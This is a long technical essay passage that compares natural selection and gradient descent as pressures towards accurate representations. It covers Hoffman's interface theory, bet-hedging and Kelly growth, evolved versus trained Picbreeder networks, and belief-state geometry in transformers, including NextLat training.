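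A single task can also require a fully veridical encoding if its payoff is different in every state. Adding tasks never reduces the number of distinctions a system needs and may increase it, depending on the tasks. But more tasks do not help a system that has too few codes. A frog limited to two codes still does best with the egg-laying interface after it takes up hunting, because that interface's error of 6.25 is the lowest possible with two codes.

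Dalla Riva also proved that selection moves a large population towards the best encoding that mutation can reach, which may not be the best one possible. In his simulations with eleven states and eleven codes, the share of animals with a fully veridical encoding ranged from about zero to 63 per cent, depending on the kind of tasks. The animals' average error hardly varied, and if anything it was highest where the most animals were veridical. Some kinds of task barely distinguished certain pairs of states, so encodings that merged those pairs had almost no extra error. Mutation produced these encodings faster than selection could remove them. A low error is therefore weak evidence that a system distinguishes the world's states.

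### Where Hoffman can still object

Hoffman could deny that the encoding is fixed. If a frog saw pools differently when it was hungry than when it was about to lay eggs, it could have a separate interface for each goal, and neither would have to be accurate. Berke and colleagues reply that human perception doesn't seem to work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They accept that psychologists still dispute how far goals can alter perception, and they make their argument conditional on the answer. Dalla Riva notes that even if goals altered perception only partly, for example through attention, the pressure towards accuracy would be weaker.

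A second reply is that making distinctions is itself a burden. Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, model this burden alongside the harm done by mistakes. In their simulations, an organism could reduce hundreds of environmental states to a few dozen codes and lose only 1 per cent of its fitness. If harmless confusions are common enough, the number of codes it needs levels off even as the environment becomes more complicated. Most distinctions might therefore not be worth making, even for an animal with many goals.

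*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect of cost from another way in which knowing less can help. Its example world has four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one task is to name the first digit. An encoding that merges 00 with 01, and 10 with 11, keeps one bit of information about the state and always gives the right answer. An encoding that merges only 00 with 10 keeps 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75 per cent of the time. The first encoding does better with less information because it always preserves the first digit.

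Throwing away information never helped by itself. The study compared every possible encoding with every finer version of it, meaning one that keeps all its distinctions and adds more. Across three tasks, the finer encoding allowed higher accuracy in 90 comparisons and equal accuracy in 45. It was never worse, because an agent can always ignore a distinction it doesn't need.

The result changes when there is a penalty for each bit of information an agent keeps. An agent that can't tell any of the states apart names the first digit correctly half the time. One that recognises only 11 is right three quarters of the time and keeps about 0.81 bits. If the penalty is more than about 0.31 units per bit, where a correct answer is worth 1, the first agent does better overall. The study doesn't include reproduction or mutation, so it can't show how often evolution would favour such an agent. It does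 show that Hoffman needs either a penalty for information or a limit on the number of codes for an interface to beat a finer encoding.

His best remaining reply is that distinguishing between states is a very weak kind of accuracy. Swapping the codes around doesn't change the error in Dalla Riva's model. The frog could have a different code for each of the four pools and still be unable to tell from the codes which pool is saltier, as if they were four random passwords. Dalla Riva reports that Prakash and other collaborators of Hoffman proved in 2020 that a single payoff function almost never preserves structures such as order when the number of states is large. Dalla Riva's result restores the distinctions between states, but it doesn't guarantee that relations between codes match relations in the world. Berke and colleagues did find that order evolved, in a world where payoffs followed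 the order and animals had only two colours.

### Many predictions from one layer

Dalla Riva's account of the best encoding applies no matter how a system acquired the encoding, so it covers trained networks as well as frogs. In a network, the activity of one layer is the encoding, the many things the network has to predict are the tasks, and the later layers turn the activity into answers. The pairwise formula is specific to squared error. But the basic result, that merging two states of the world increases the loss unless they call for the same predictions, holds for any loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities are right, including cross-entropy.

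Consider a story in which Anna puts a key in a drawer and Ben moves it to a shelf while she is out. If such stories always continued with Ben fetching the key, a network could represent this story the same way as one in which Anna watched him move it. Once some stories continue with Anna looking for the key, representing both the same way makes the network's predictions worse. Varied text therefore creates pressure to track more of the situation. This pressure applies only to differences that affect the text, and it is weak for those that rarely do. Similarly, a network predicting legal moves could represent two board positions the same way if they allow the same moves.

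The result carries over only if the encoding is fixed across tasks. In a transformer, this depends on word order, since information passes only from earlier words to later ones. If a question about Anna comes before the story, the network can encode the story to suit that question, which amounts to a separate interface for each goal. If the question comes afterwards, the network has already encoded the story, so that encoding has to serve any question that might follow.

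Even a fixed encoding could consist of several interfaces. Berke and colleagues point out that an animal that can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks could use a separate dimension for each task. The frog could have one signal for "good for eggs" and another for "good for larvae". Together they would distinguish fresh pools, very salty pools and the two in between, which is every distinction the frog needs, but neither signal would measure salt. A network layer may contain thousands of numbers, so it has room for many such signals.

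A layer could also meet Dalla Riva's standard by copying its input, because a perfect copy of the story keeps every distinction in it, and his model doesn't limit how much work a system does to get from a code to an answer. Real networks have a limited number of later layers to do that work. Training puts pressure on a layer to work out where the key is, and where Anna thinks it is, when the layer is too small to hold a copy of the story, or when later layers can't easily work this out from a copy for each prediction.

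## How far is training a network like natural selection?

Levinstein and Herrmann's argument from animals to networks works only if gradient descent rewards accuracy in roughly the way natural selection does. In one simple model of evolution, wrong probabilities reduce a lineage's growth rate by exactly the amount they would increase a language model's loss.

### Loss and growth

Suppose that p(w) is the true probability of each possible next word w in some context, and that a model gives it the probability q(w). The model's average loss is

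−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The first term on the right is the entropy, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would face. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which measures the extra loss from wrong probabilities. It is zero when the predicted probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the results are in bits, and one bit equals 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used in the murder mystery. If only two words are possible, and a model gives a probability of 90 per cent to a word that appears 70 per cent of the time, its extra loss is 0.22 bits.

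The same divergence appears in the growth of desert plants, as Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) showed in *The fitness value of information*. Some years are wet and some are dry, and a plant can hedge its bets by producing some seeds that germinate at once and others that wait. In the simplest model, each seed suits one kind of year and dies in the other. In a year of kind e, a lineage's size is multiplied by x(e) × d(e), where x(e) is the share of its seeds that suit such a year and d(e) is the number of offspring each survivor leaves. If that kind of year has probability p(e), the average logarithm of the yearly growth is

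growth = Σ p(e) log d(e) − entropy of p − divergence between p and x

Only the last term depends on the mix of seeds, so the lineage grows fastest when the mix matches the odds of each kind of year. If 70 per cent of years are wet but 90 per cent of the seeds are suited to wet years, the lineage loses 0.22 bits of growth a year, which makes it about 14 per cent smaller each year than it would have been with the right mix.

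The two losses agree because both scores are products. A lineage's size is the product of its yearly growth factors, just as a model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the same rule for a gambler who reinvests all his money. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler's money grows fastest when he bets on each outcome in proportion to its probability and ignores the posted odds. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) concludes that selection favours the type with the most accurate probabilistic model of its environment.

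A mixture of seeds is a model only in a loose sense, since no plant in the lineage has an estimate of the chance of rain. In an earlier paper with the same title as the 2010 one, Bergstrom and Lachmann state that the result also requires all the organisms to face the same environment each year, as they do in a drought. When each organism's risk is separate, as in the snakes and leopards example, a lineage does best by investing everything in the option with the highest average payoff. Kelly makes the same contrast with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

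Another condition is that the wrong kind of seed dies. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues relax this condition in an example where the wet-year type leaves five offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, while the dry-year type leaves three in a dry year and one in a wet year. If the chance of a wet year is above 5/7, the lineage should produce only the wet-year type. Now suppose a cue reveals whether that chance is 75 or 95 per cent, with each equally common. Both are above 5/7, so the lineage should produce only the wet-year type in either case, and a plant that can't detect the cue loses nothing. A predictor that ignored the cue would give 85 per cent every time and lose an average of 0.06 bits per prediction.

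In these models, a cue provably can't add more to growth than the information it carries about the environment. Selection therefore rewards using a cue at most as strongly as a prediction task does, and often less strongly.

### The price of treating two contexts alike

The divergence also measures how much worse a network predicts when it misses a distinction. Suppose that in half of the stories about Anna's key, she is out when Ben moves it from the drawer to the shelf. When she comes to look for it, the next word is "drawer" 90 per cent of the time and "shelf" otherwise. In the other half, she may have been watching from the doorway, and the two words are equally likely. A network that represents both kinds of story in the same way can do no better than giving "drawer" the average probability, 0.7, in both.

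| Story | True probability of "drawer" | Network's probability | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna was out | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.168 bits |
| Anna may have watched | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.126 bits |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.147 bits |

The selection pressure to tell the stories apart is therefore 0.147 bits each time this word comes up. In the model where the wrong seeds die, a cue that separated years with a 90 per cent chance of rain from years with a 50 per cent chance would add exactly the same amount to a lineage's yearly growth, or about 11 per cent more offspring a year. If two lineages started at equal size and only one used the cue, the one using it would outnumber the other by about 26,000 to one after a century.

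The extra loss falls quickly as the contexts become more alike. If the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.68, the gap would be a tenth as wide, but the extra loss would be only about a hundredth as large, or 0.0014 bits.

The benefit of telling the stories apart is also proportional to how often the contexts occur. If the network has to choose between "drawer" and "shelf" at one token in a million, the distinction reduces its average loss by only 0.00000015 bits per token. The choice would still come up ten million times in a training run of ten trillion tokens, so the network would have plenty of chances to learn it. At one token in a billion, the choice would come up 10,000 times. Whether the network learns the distinction then depends largely on whether it has spare weights, because learning common patterns reduces the loss much more. The calculation covers only the next word, and two contexts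 can give the same probabilities for the next word but different ones for later words.

### Evolving a network by mutation

Two processes can reward the same thing and still arrive at different places. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, worked out when evolution by mutation takes the same path as gradient descent. Their procedure needs no calculation of slopes:

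1. Start with a network and measure its loss.
2. Add a small random number to every weight at once.
3. Measure the loss again. Keep the mutation if the loss has not gone up. If it has, keep the mutation with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows.
4. Repeat.

A mutation that points downhill is more likely to survive step 3 than one that points uphill, and the sideways movements cancel out over many runs. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as the mutations become very small, each run follows gradient descent plus random noise, and the average over many runs follows gradient descent. If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average path still points straight downhill, but the length of each step no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

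They checked this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. They averaged 1,000 evolutionary runs for a network with 90 weights, and 100 runs for one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. In both cases the averaged weights closely matched those from gradient descent. With larger mutations the weights no longer matched closely, although the networks could still learn unless the mutations were too large.

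Under these conditions, a heuristic that traps gradient descent would also trap evolution. But the conditions are narrow, because the procedure changes a single network with a fixed architecture. Whitelam and colleagues say that schemes with interacting populations or changing architectures don't reduce to simple gradient descent, and natural selection has both.

Their formulas also show that blind mutation is slow. When every mutation that increases the loss is rejected, the average downhill movement per step is about 0.4 times the size of a typical change to one weight, however many weights there are. The random movement grows with the square root of the number of weights, so in a network with a billion weights, the random part of a step would be more than 50,000 times as large as the downhill part.

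### Differences that matter for accuracy

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a gene for slightly better eyesight can disappear because its owner had bad teeth or was unlucky. Chance outweighs any advantage much smaller than one divided by the size of the population. In a population of 100,000, an advantage as small as the one from telling Anna's stories apart at one token in a million would make no difference. Gradient descent works out the effect of each weight separately, so it can build on much smaller advantages, which favours accuracy.

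Gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Suppose a prediction improves in proportion to a × b, where a and b are two weights. If both are zero, changing either one alone does nothing, so gradient descent leaves both at zero. Random starting weights are rarely exactly zero, so in practice the slope is usually very shallow and learning starts slowly. Evolution has a similar problem with organs that need several parts to work, but it can also make large jumps, for example by duplicating genes.

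Training on prediction also removes one of the main reasons why selection might favour false beliefs in animals. The jumpy mouse did well because fleeing from nothing did it less harm than failing to flee from a predator. A language model in training only predicts text and never has to decide whether to flee, so it has no similar reason to overestimate danger.

A network also needs fewer extra resources than an animal to make a distinction. A fly uses energy to maintain its retina, but a network's designers fix its size before training, and running it takes about the same amount of computing whether or not its weights separate two kinds of story. Hoffman's argument requires either a penalty for information or a shortage of codes. Training includes little of the penalty, apart from a common extra term in the loss that discourages large weights. A network does have a limited number of weights,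 but this shortage pushes out the distinctions that help prediction least, so a distinction that helps only a little can survive if there is room for it.

Rarity is a bigger problem for networks than for animals. An animal may meet a deadly mushroom only once in its life, but selection can still strongly favour recognising it, because eating it is fatal. A network's training loss gives the word after "The death cap is" the same weight as the word after "The bowler hat is". Training favours knowledge in proportion to how often text depends on it and how much it changes the predictions, so there is little pressure to learn a vital fact that people seldom write about.

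Finally, the loss depends only on a network's outputs. A network that uses a simple method has the same loss as one that uses many special cases, provided they give the same probabilities. Natural selection doesn't act directly on an animal's thoughts either, but because brains use energy, it favours less wasteful ways of producing the right behaviour.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with effectively identical outputs. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by turning the coordinates of each pixel into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. A program then mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. One line of descent led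 to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, and it learned to draw the same skull. Because the inputs are the pixels of one picture, the researchers could also draw each neuron's activity for every input as a single picture.

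In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and remained through the final layer. Separate neurons corresponded to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contained irregular patterns, and left-right symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, changing another made the skull wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers call the trained network's internal states fractured, because separate pieces handle what should be one idea, and entangled, because things that should be independent interfere with each other.

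Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. These results count against the objection that the trained network might be just as tidy if researchers looked at combinations of neurons.

The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that evolution finds better representations than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley in which the same evolutionary program had to reproduce particular Picbreeder images, and produced much more bloated networks than the ones that originally generated them. Evolution towards a fixed target may therefore have the same fault as gradient descent.

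No one chose the skull picture's ancestors to match a target. They became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited the symmetry. People also like symmetry, so human taste may account for some of the organisation. Natural selection also builds new organs out of old ones, but no person chooses which organisms reproduce.

The skull is also unusually easy to memorise. The network was trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw, so learning that skulls are symmetrical would not have helped it. A language model constantly has to predict sentences it was not trained on, and a general rule can reduce the loss on these where a set of special cases fails. Kumar and colleagues suggest training networks on many skulls to see whether enough of them would lead a network to represent the symmetry internally.

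Their evidence from language models is thinner. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. That suggests it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 got such sums right, but they admit that it may have had either a single procedure for adding or separate procedures that covered more cases.

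The difference matters even when every output is right. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes it as a difference between two representations that match in everything anyone observes but diverge when someone intervenes. With the skulls, the intervention was to change a weight, which further training also does. If a network has separate machinery for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a better method in calculus won't improve its arithmetic in physics. By the same reasoning, a network could store a fact in several places, so correcting it in one context would leave the old version in use in others.

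### Can gradient descent find the tidy version?

Two later experiments suggest that it sometimes can. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the wiring of an evolved network but reset its adjustable weights to random values. Gradient descent then produced partly symmetrical internal patterns, so some of the tidiness seems to come from the wiring.

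Do and colleagues also tried to find good wiring without evolution. Their method repeatedly removes neurons that nearly duplicate others in the same layer and retrains the rest. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model that interprets images whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut down by three standard methods scored zero for all three test pictures, while those cut down by their own method always scored above zero. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell with more or fewer. Gradient descent can therefore find good wiring, but only for some architectures. The score also depends on the judgement of that AI model, which Do and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect measure.

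Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed what training rewards. Two of the team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull paper. The team first repeated that paper's result with a Picbreeder butterfly. They then added a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress. The first network's neurons became more symmetrical and regular, though not in every run, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate.

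They also tested whether tidier internal states help a network with problems it hasn't seen. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic on the remainders left after dividing by 97. They used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and the other half for testing. In one run with the usual penalty on large weights, the network got at least 99 per cent of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but got almost none of the unseen problems right for tens of thousands of steps before it learned to solve them.

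Across eight runs, the median time to reach 99 per cent on the unseen problems was 98,000 steps. The most effective version of the new penalty, which acted on how the transformer passes information between tokens, cut this to 8,000. A network could thus do well on the training problems while failing almost completely on the rest, and a penalty on internal states made the general solution arrive much sooner. Without either penalty, all eight networks still reached that solution, after a median of 1.255 million steps.

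## What must a system track to predict well?

The next word in a text often depends on something the text doesn't state, such as where Anna thinks her key is. Researchers study a simplified version of this problem with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a visible symbol with each move. The chances of each symbol and move depend only on the current state. Because researchers set these chances, they can calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would track, and then look for it in a trained network.

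### Same next symbol, different futures

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle. An observer who knows the rules but starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of one third. After each symbol, the observer revises these probabilities with an update rule:

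new b(j) = Σ b(i) × P(x and j | i) / P(x)

This is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that keeps changing. Here b(i) is the probability the observer gave to state i before seeing symbol x, and P(x and j | i) is the chance that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. The sum runs over every state i. Dividing by P(x), the probability the observer gave to x in advance, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

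Suppose the first symbol is 0. If the process was at its fixed 0, it was certain to produce 0, and the fixed 1 comes next. If it was at the random bit, it had an even chance of producing 0, and the fixed 0 comes next. The two cases have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so the observer now assigns probability 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

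| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three probabilities in each row are a belief state, which is a summary of the past that keeps all the information useful for predicting the whole future. "Belief state" is a technical term, and whether such a summary counts as a belief in the ordinary sense is a separate question.

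The next symbol is equally uncertain after "01" and after "10", but the symbol after next is not. After "01" the random bit comes next and the fixed 0 follows it, so the symbol after next is always 0. After "10" it is 0 only a quarter of the time. If the next symbol is 0 in both cases, the sequences become "010", which is always followed by 0, and "100", which is always followed by 1. An observer who had recorded the same thing for "01" and "10" could then only give even odds, and would incur a full bit of loss on a symbol that was completely predictable.

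Next-token training scores only one token at a time, but it can still reward information about the distant future, because a difference between two futures must eventually appear in some next token. A predictor that has discarded the information that distinguishes them by then will predict that token less accurately.

Predicting a process can also take more states than producing it, because the observer has to know the rules and work out where the process currently is. This process has three hidden states, but the table lists seven belief states. The observer is sure of the place in the cycle in three of them and still unsure in the other four.

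### A fractal in the network's activity

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states, each of which favours a different letter (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time and moves to each of the others 5 per cent of the time. It then produces the new state's favoured letter 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 7.5 per cent of the time.

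An observer who sees an A gives the A state a probability of 85 per cent. A second A raises this to 97 per cent. If the second letter is a B instead, the observer gives 59 per cent to the B state, 36 per cent to the A state and 5 per cent to the C state. Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The update rule moves the point in one of three ways, depending on the new letter. Because the same three moves are repeated, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller, distorted copies of itself.

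The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. It had four layers, represented each letter with 64 numbers and saw at most ten letters at a time. They ran every possible input through the network and fitted a linear regression, which predicts each of the observer's three probabilities from a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the last layer. When they plotted the regression's predictions, they got the fractal.

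A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern that isn't in the network, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the regression's error fell along with the network's loss. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers kept the fractal but assigned its points to the wrong inputs, the regression put every input near the centre of the triangle.

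The result confirms a detailed prediction about the network's activity. But it is little evidence that networks track information useful only for predicting the distant future, because in this process the next-letter probabilities determine the belief state. The chance that the next letter is A, for example, is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the A state. Any network that outputs the right letter probabilities must therefore contain the belief state in some form.

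A second process helps distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that represents only next-bit predictions. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The process needs only five hidden states, but an observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. Distances between the true belief states accounted for nearly all of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for much less (R² = 0.31).

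The researchers fitted the regression to the true belief states, so the figure of 0.95 shows that the network contains this information in a linear form. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the researchers didn't test whether the network calculates anything like the update rule. The linear form was still a discovery, because a transformer can predict this process perfectly without it, as another researcher had shown by setting a transformer's weights by hand.

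For this second process, the regression failed on each layer alone, including the last. It worked only when the researchers gave it the activity of all the layers together.

### Tracking several things at once

Ordinary text depends on many hidden things, such as who is speaking, where they are and what mood they are in. Tracking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five hidden processes with three states each have 243 combinations, so a joint code that gives a probability to every combination needs 242 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the last follows from the rest. Tracking each process separately takes two numbers per process, or ten in total.

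In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran five hidden processes side by side: three copies of the ABC process and two others of similar size. At each step they combined the five outputs into one of 432 tokens. The tokens were numbered arbitrarily, so the numbers themselves did not reveal that there were five parts.

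Before training, it took about 100 independent directions to cover 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity. By the end, it took about 11. A joint code would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 numbers per token, too few for a full joint code, but networks with 480 gave similar results. Each process also had its own directions, nearly at right angles to those of the others, so the network could change its estimate for one process with little effect on the rest.

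In the Picbreeder skull example, gradient descent mixed features that should have been independent. Here it separated such features without an added penalty for mixing them, perhaps because this network constantly had to predict new sequences.

A system that tracks hidden facts separately loses information when the evidence links them. Suppose there are two switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and a report that both are up. Half of all such reports are accurate and the other half are random. The correct probability that both switches are up is 62.5 per cent. Each switch on its own has a 75 per cent chance of being up, so a system that tracks them separately and multiplies gets only 56.25 per cent. Multiplying gives the wrong answer because the report is either accurate about both switches or random about both.

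Shai and colleagues created the same difficulty by replacing some tokens at random. Whatever the share of random tokens, the network's activity first shrank to about ten directions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there when the share was small, but when the share was larger it later spread into more directions and the predictions improved. Early in training, the networks treated the processes as independent even though the evidence had linked them, which raised their loss. This is an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that the data doesn't require. It leads a network quickly to a useful simplification, but the simplification can be false, and training moves the network away from it only if it reduces accuracy enough.

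In each process, as in the simple ABC experiment, the belief state and the prediction of the next output can each be worked out from the other. These results are therefore about how a network arranges what it tracks, and they add no evidence on whether it tracks more than it needs to predict the next token.

### Why a transformer can do without a summary

Older recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a single internal state of fixed size, so they can't recover any information they drop from it. Shai and colleagues cite a 2001 proof which implies that a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must keep a full belief state in its internal state. Transformers keep their activity for all the earlier tokens and can use it at any later point. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that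 this removes the pressure to compress the past into a summary.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a network can predict every letter as well as possible, even though its last-layer activity after the first letter contains nothing about how the sequence will end. Half of all sequences are ACA and the other half are BCB. The second letter is always C, so the network can have exactly the same last-layer activity after A as after B. When it reaches the C, it looks back at the first letter and predicts the last one correctly. Its loss is one bit for the first letter, which is unpredictable, and zero for the others, so no predictor can do better.

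The counterexample concerns the last layer, and Shai and colleagues also found in 2024 that the last layer could lack the belief state. They proposed that the full belief state must instead be present across all the layers at each token. This is true for ACA and BCB, because the first letter enters the network at the bottom layer.

But the proposal doesn't hold in general, because it fails if the sequences are one letter longer, ACCA and BCCB. At the first C, a transformer only has to predict another C, so none of its layers there needs information about the first letter. At the second C, it can attend directly to the first letter. A transformer can therefore predict perfectly without having a belief state at every token, even counting all the layers. Shai and colleagues' result is evidence about what gradient descent found in small networks, and the counterexamples show that it could have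 found something else.

A transformer has to work out a hidden fact by the time the fact affects a prediction, using a fixed number of layers. Until then, it can leave the evidence in its context without inferring the fact.

A network can also fail to learn a hidden fact that does affect the loss. Hu and colleagues studied a puzzle, introduced by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, in which several paths lead out from a starting point. The network sees a jumbled list of the connections, the starting point and the goal, and has to produce the path from start to goal. The only decision is which path to take from the starting point, because each later point has just one connection leading onwards.

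During training, the network sees the correct path up to the point it has to predict. It quickly learns to follow the single onward connection, which gives it every step but the first. With five possible paths, guessing the first step gives a loss of 1.61 on that token, so selection pressure to learn the right choice is strong. Yet networks trained on next-token prediction kept guessing. Hu and colleagues proved that once a network has learned the shortcut, learning to choose the first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any single bit reverses the answer, so a partly correct rule barely improves predictions and gives gradient descent almost no signal to follow.

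### Training a network to keep a summary

Teoh and colleagues changed the training task to restore the missing pressure. In their method, NextLat, a small additional network receives the transformer's last-layer activity at one token, along with the next token, and predicts the last-layer activity at that next token. Training adjusts the transformer to make this prediction possible, and the additional network can be removed afterwards.

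They proved that a transformer's last-layer activity must be a belief state if two conditions hold. The activity at each token must give the right probabilities for the next token, and the activity at one token plus the next token must be enough to predict the activity that follows. The proof works backwards from the end of a sequence:

1. At the second-last token, only one token remains. The activity gives the right probabilities for it, so it is a belief state.
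2. Suppose that the activity at some later token is a belief state. The activity one token earlier gives the right probabilities for the next token and, for each possible next token, the activity that follows.
3. Together these give the right probabilities for the entire rest of the sequence, so the earlier activity is a belief state too.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers every token back to the first.

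For the sequences ACA and BCB, a transformer would break the second condition if its activity were the same after A as after B. The additional network would receive the same inputs in both cases, the shared activity and a C, but would have to predict two different results, because the activity after AC leads to an A and the activity after BC leads to a B. The transformer can remove this error only if its activity after A differs from its activity after B.

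The theorem assumes that training meets both conditions perfectly, but real training doesn't. Teoh and colleagues therefore compared NextLat with ordinary next-token training on several tasks. In one, transformers learned from random routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. In another, they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The team also trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

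| Test | Next-token training | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal, on familiar kinds of route | 100% | 100% |
| Routes between new pairs of places are valid | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Routes remain valid despite random detours | 85% | 95% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same junction | 65% | 71% |
| Number puzzles solved | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| Average score on language tests | 58.8% | 59.2% |
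| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.52 | 10.88 |

The two methods are indistinguishable on the next-turn test, but their internal activity differs considerably. By one measure, the ordinary Manhattan network's activity varied in about 160 directions and the NextLat network's in about 53. On the path puzzle, NextLat found the right path nearly every time for all three sizes the team tried.

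Some of these gains may come from training the network to predict further ahead rather than from belief states. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead also kept 95 per cent of its routes valid despite detours and solved 57.3 per cent of the number puzzles, even though Hu and colleagues proved that this kind of training doesn't guarantee a belief state either.

The last row of the table matters most for the selection argument. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the NextLat language model's next-token loss was about 0.03 per token higher than that of the model without an extra incentive to summarise. The model without that incentive was therefore slightly better at predicting the next token of ordinary text. A compact summary seems to help mainly with planning and unfamiliar situations.

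Carrying a summary forward also helps with long calculations. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track repeated reshufflings of five items, using sequences of 12 tokens. Neither the ordinary transformer nor the NextLat one could handle much longer sequences. But the small additional network, which uses only the current summary and the next token, was over 95 per cent accurate on sequences of 36 tokens when run on its own. A method that carries a summary forward can repeat the same update any number of times, whereas a transformer has to finish in a fixed number of layers.

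Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, used NextLat to train language models on only 10 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters. These models predicted measurements of human reading better than models trained only on the next token, and improved on five of seven language tasks after further training. Changing how the transformers passed information between tokens had a larger effect on grammar than NextLat did.

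### A hidden variable in English text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind English, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief state for an ordinary sentence. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a hidden variable to the text. Google's language model Gemma 2 wrote 400,000 short documents. At each token, Jerpelea pushed the model's internal activity in one of eight directions, which slightly changed the words it was likely to choose. Jerpelea arranged the eight unrelated directions in a ring. At each new token, the active direction had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours.

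Jerpelea knew the rules of the ring and could calculate what Gemma was likely to write under each of the eight pushes, so the update rule gave the exact probability of each direction at every token. A new transformer with 110 million weights was then trained on the documents alone, and a linear regression was used to try to recover those probabilities from its activations.

In the best layer, the regression accounted for about half the variation in the correct probabilities (R² = 0.49). Its top choice was the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing and 76.2 per cent for an observer with full knowledge of Gemma and the ring.

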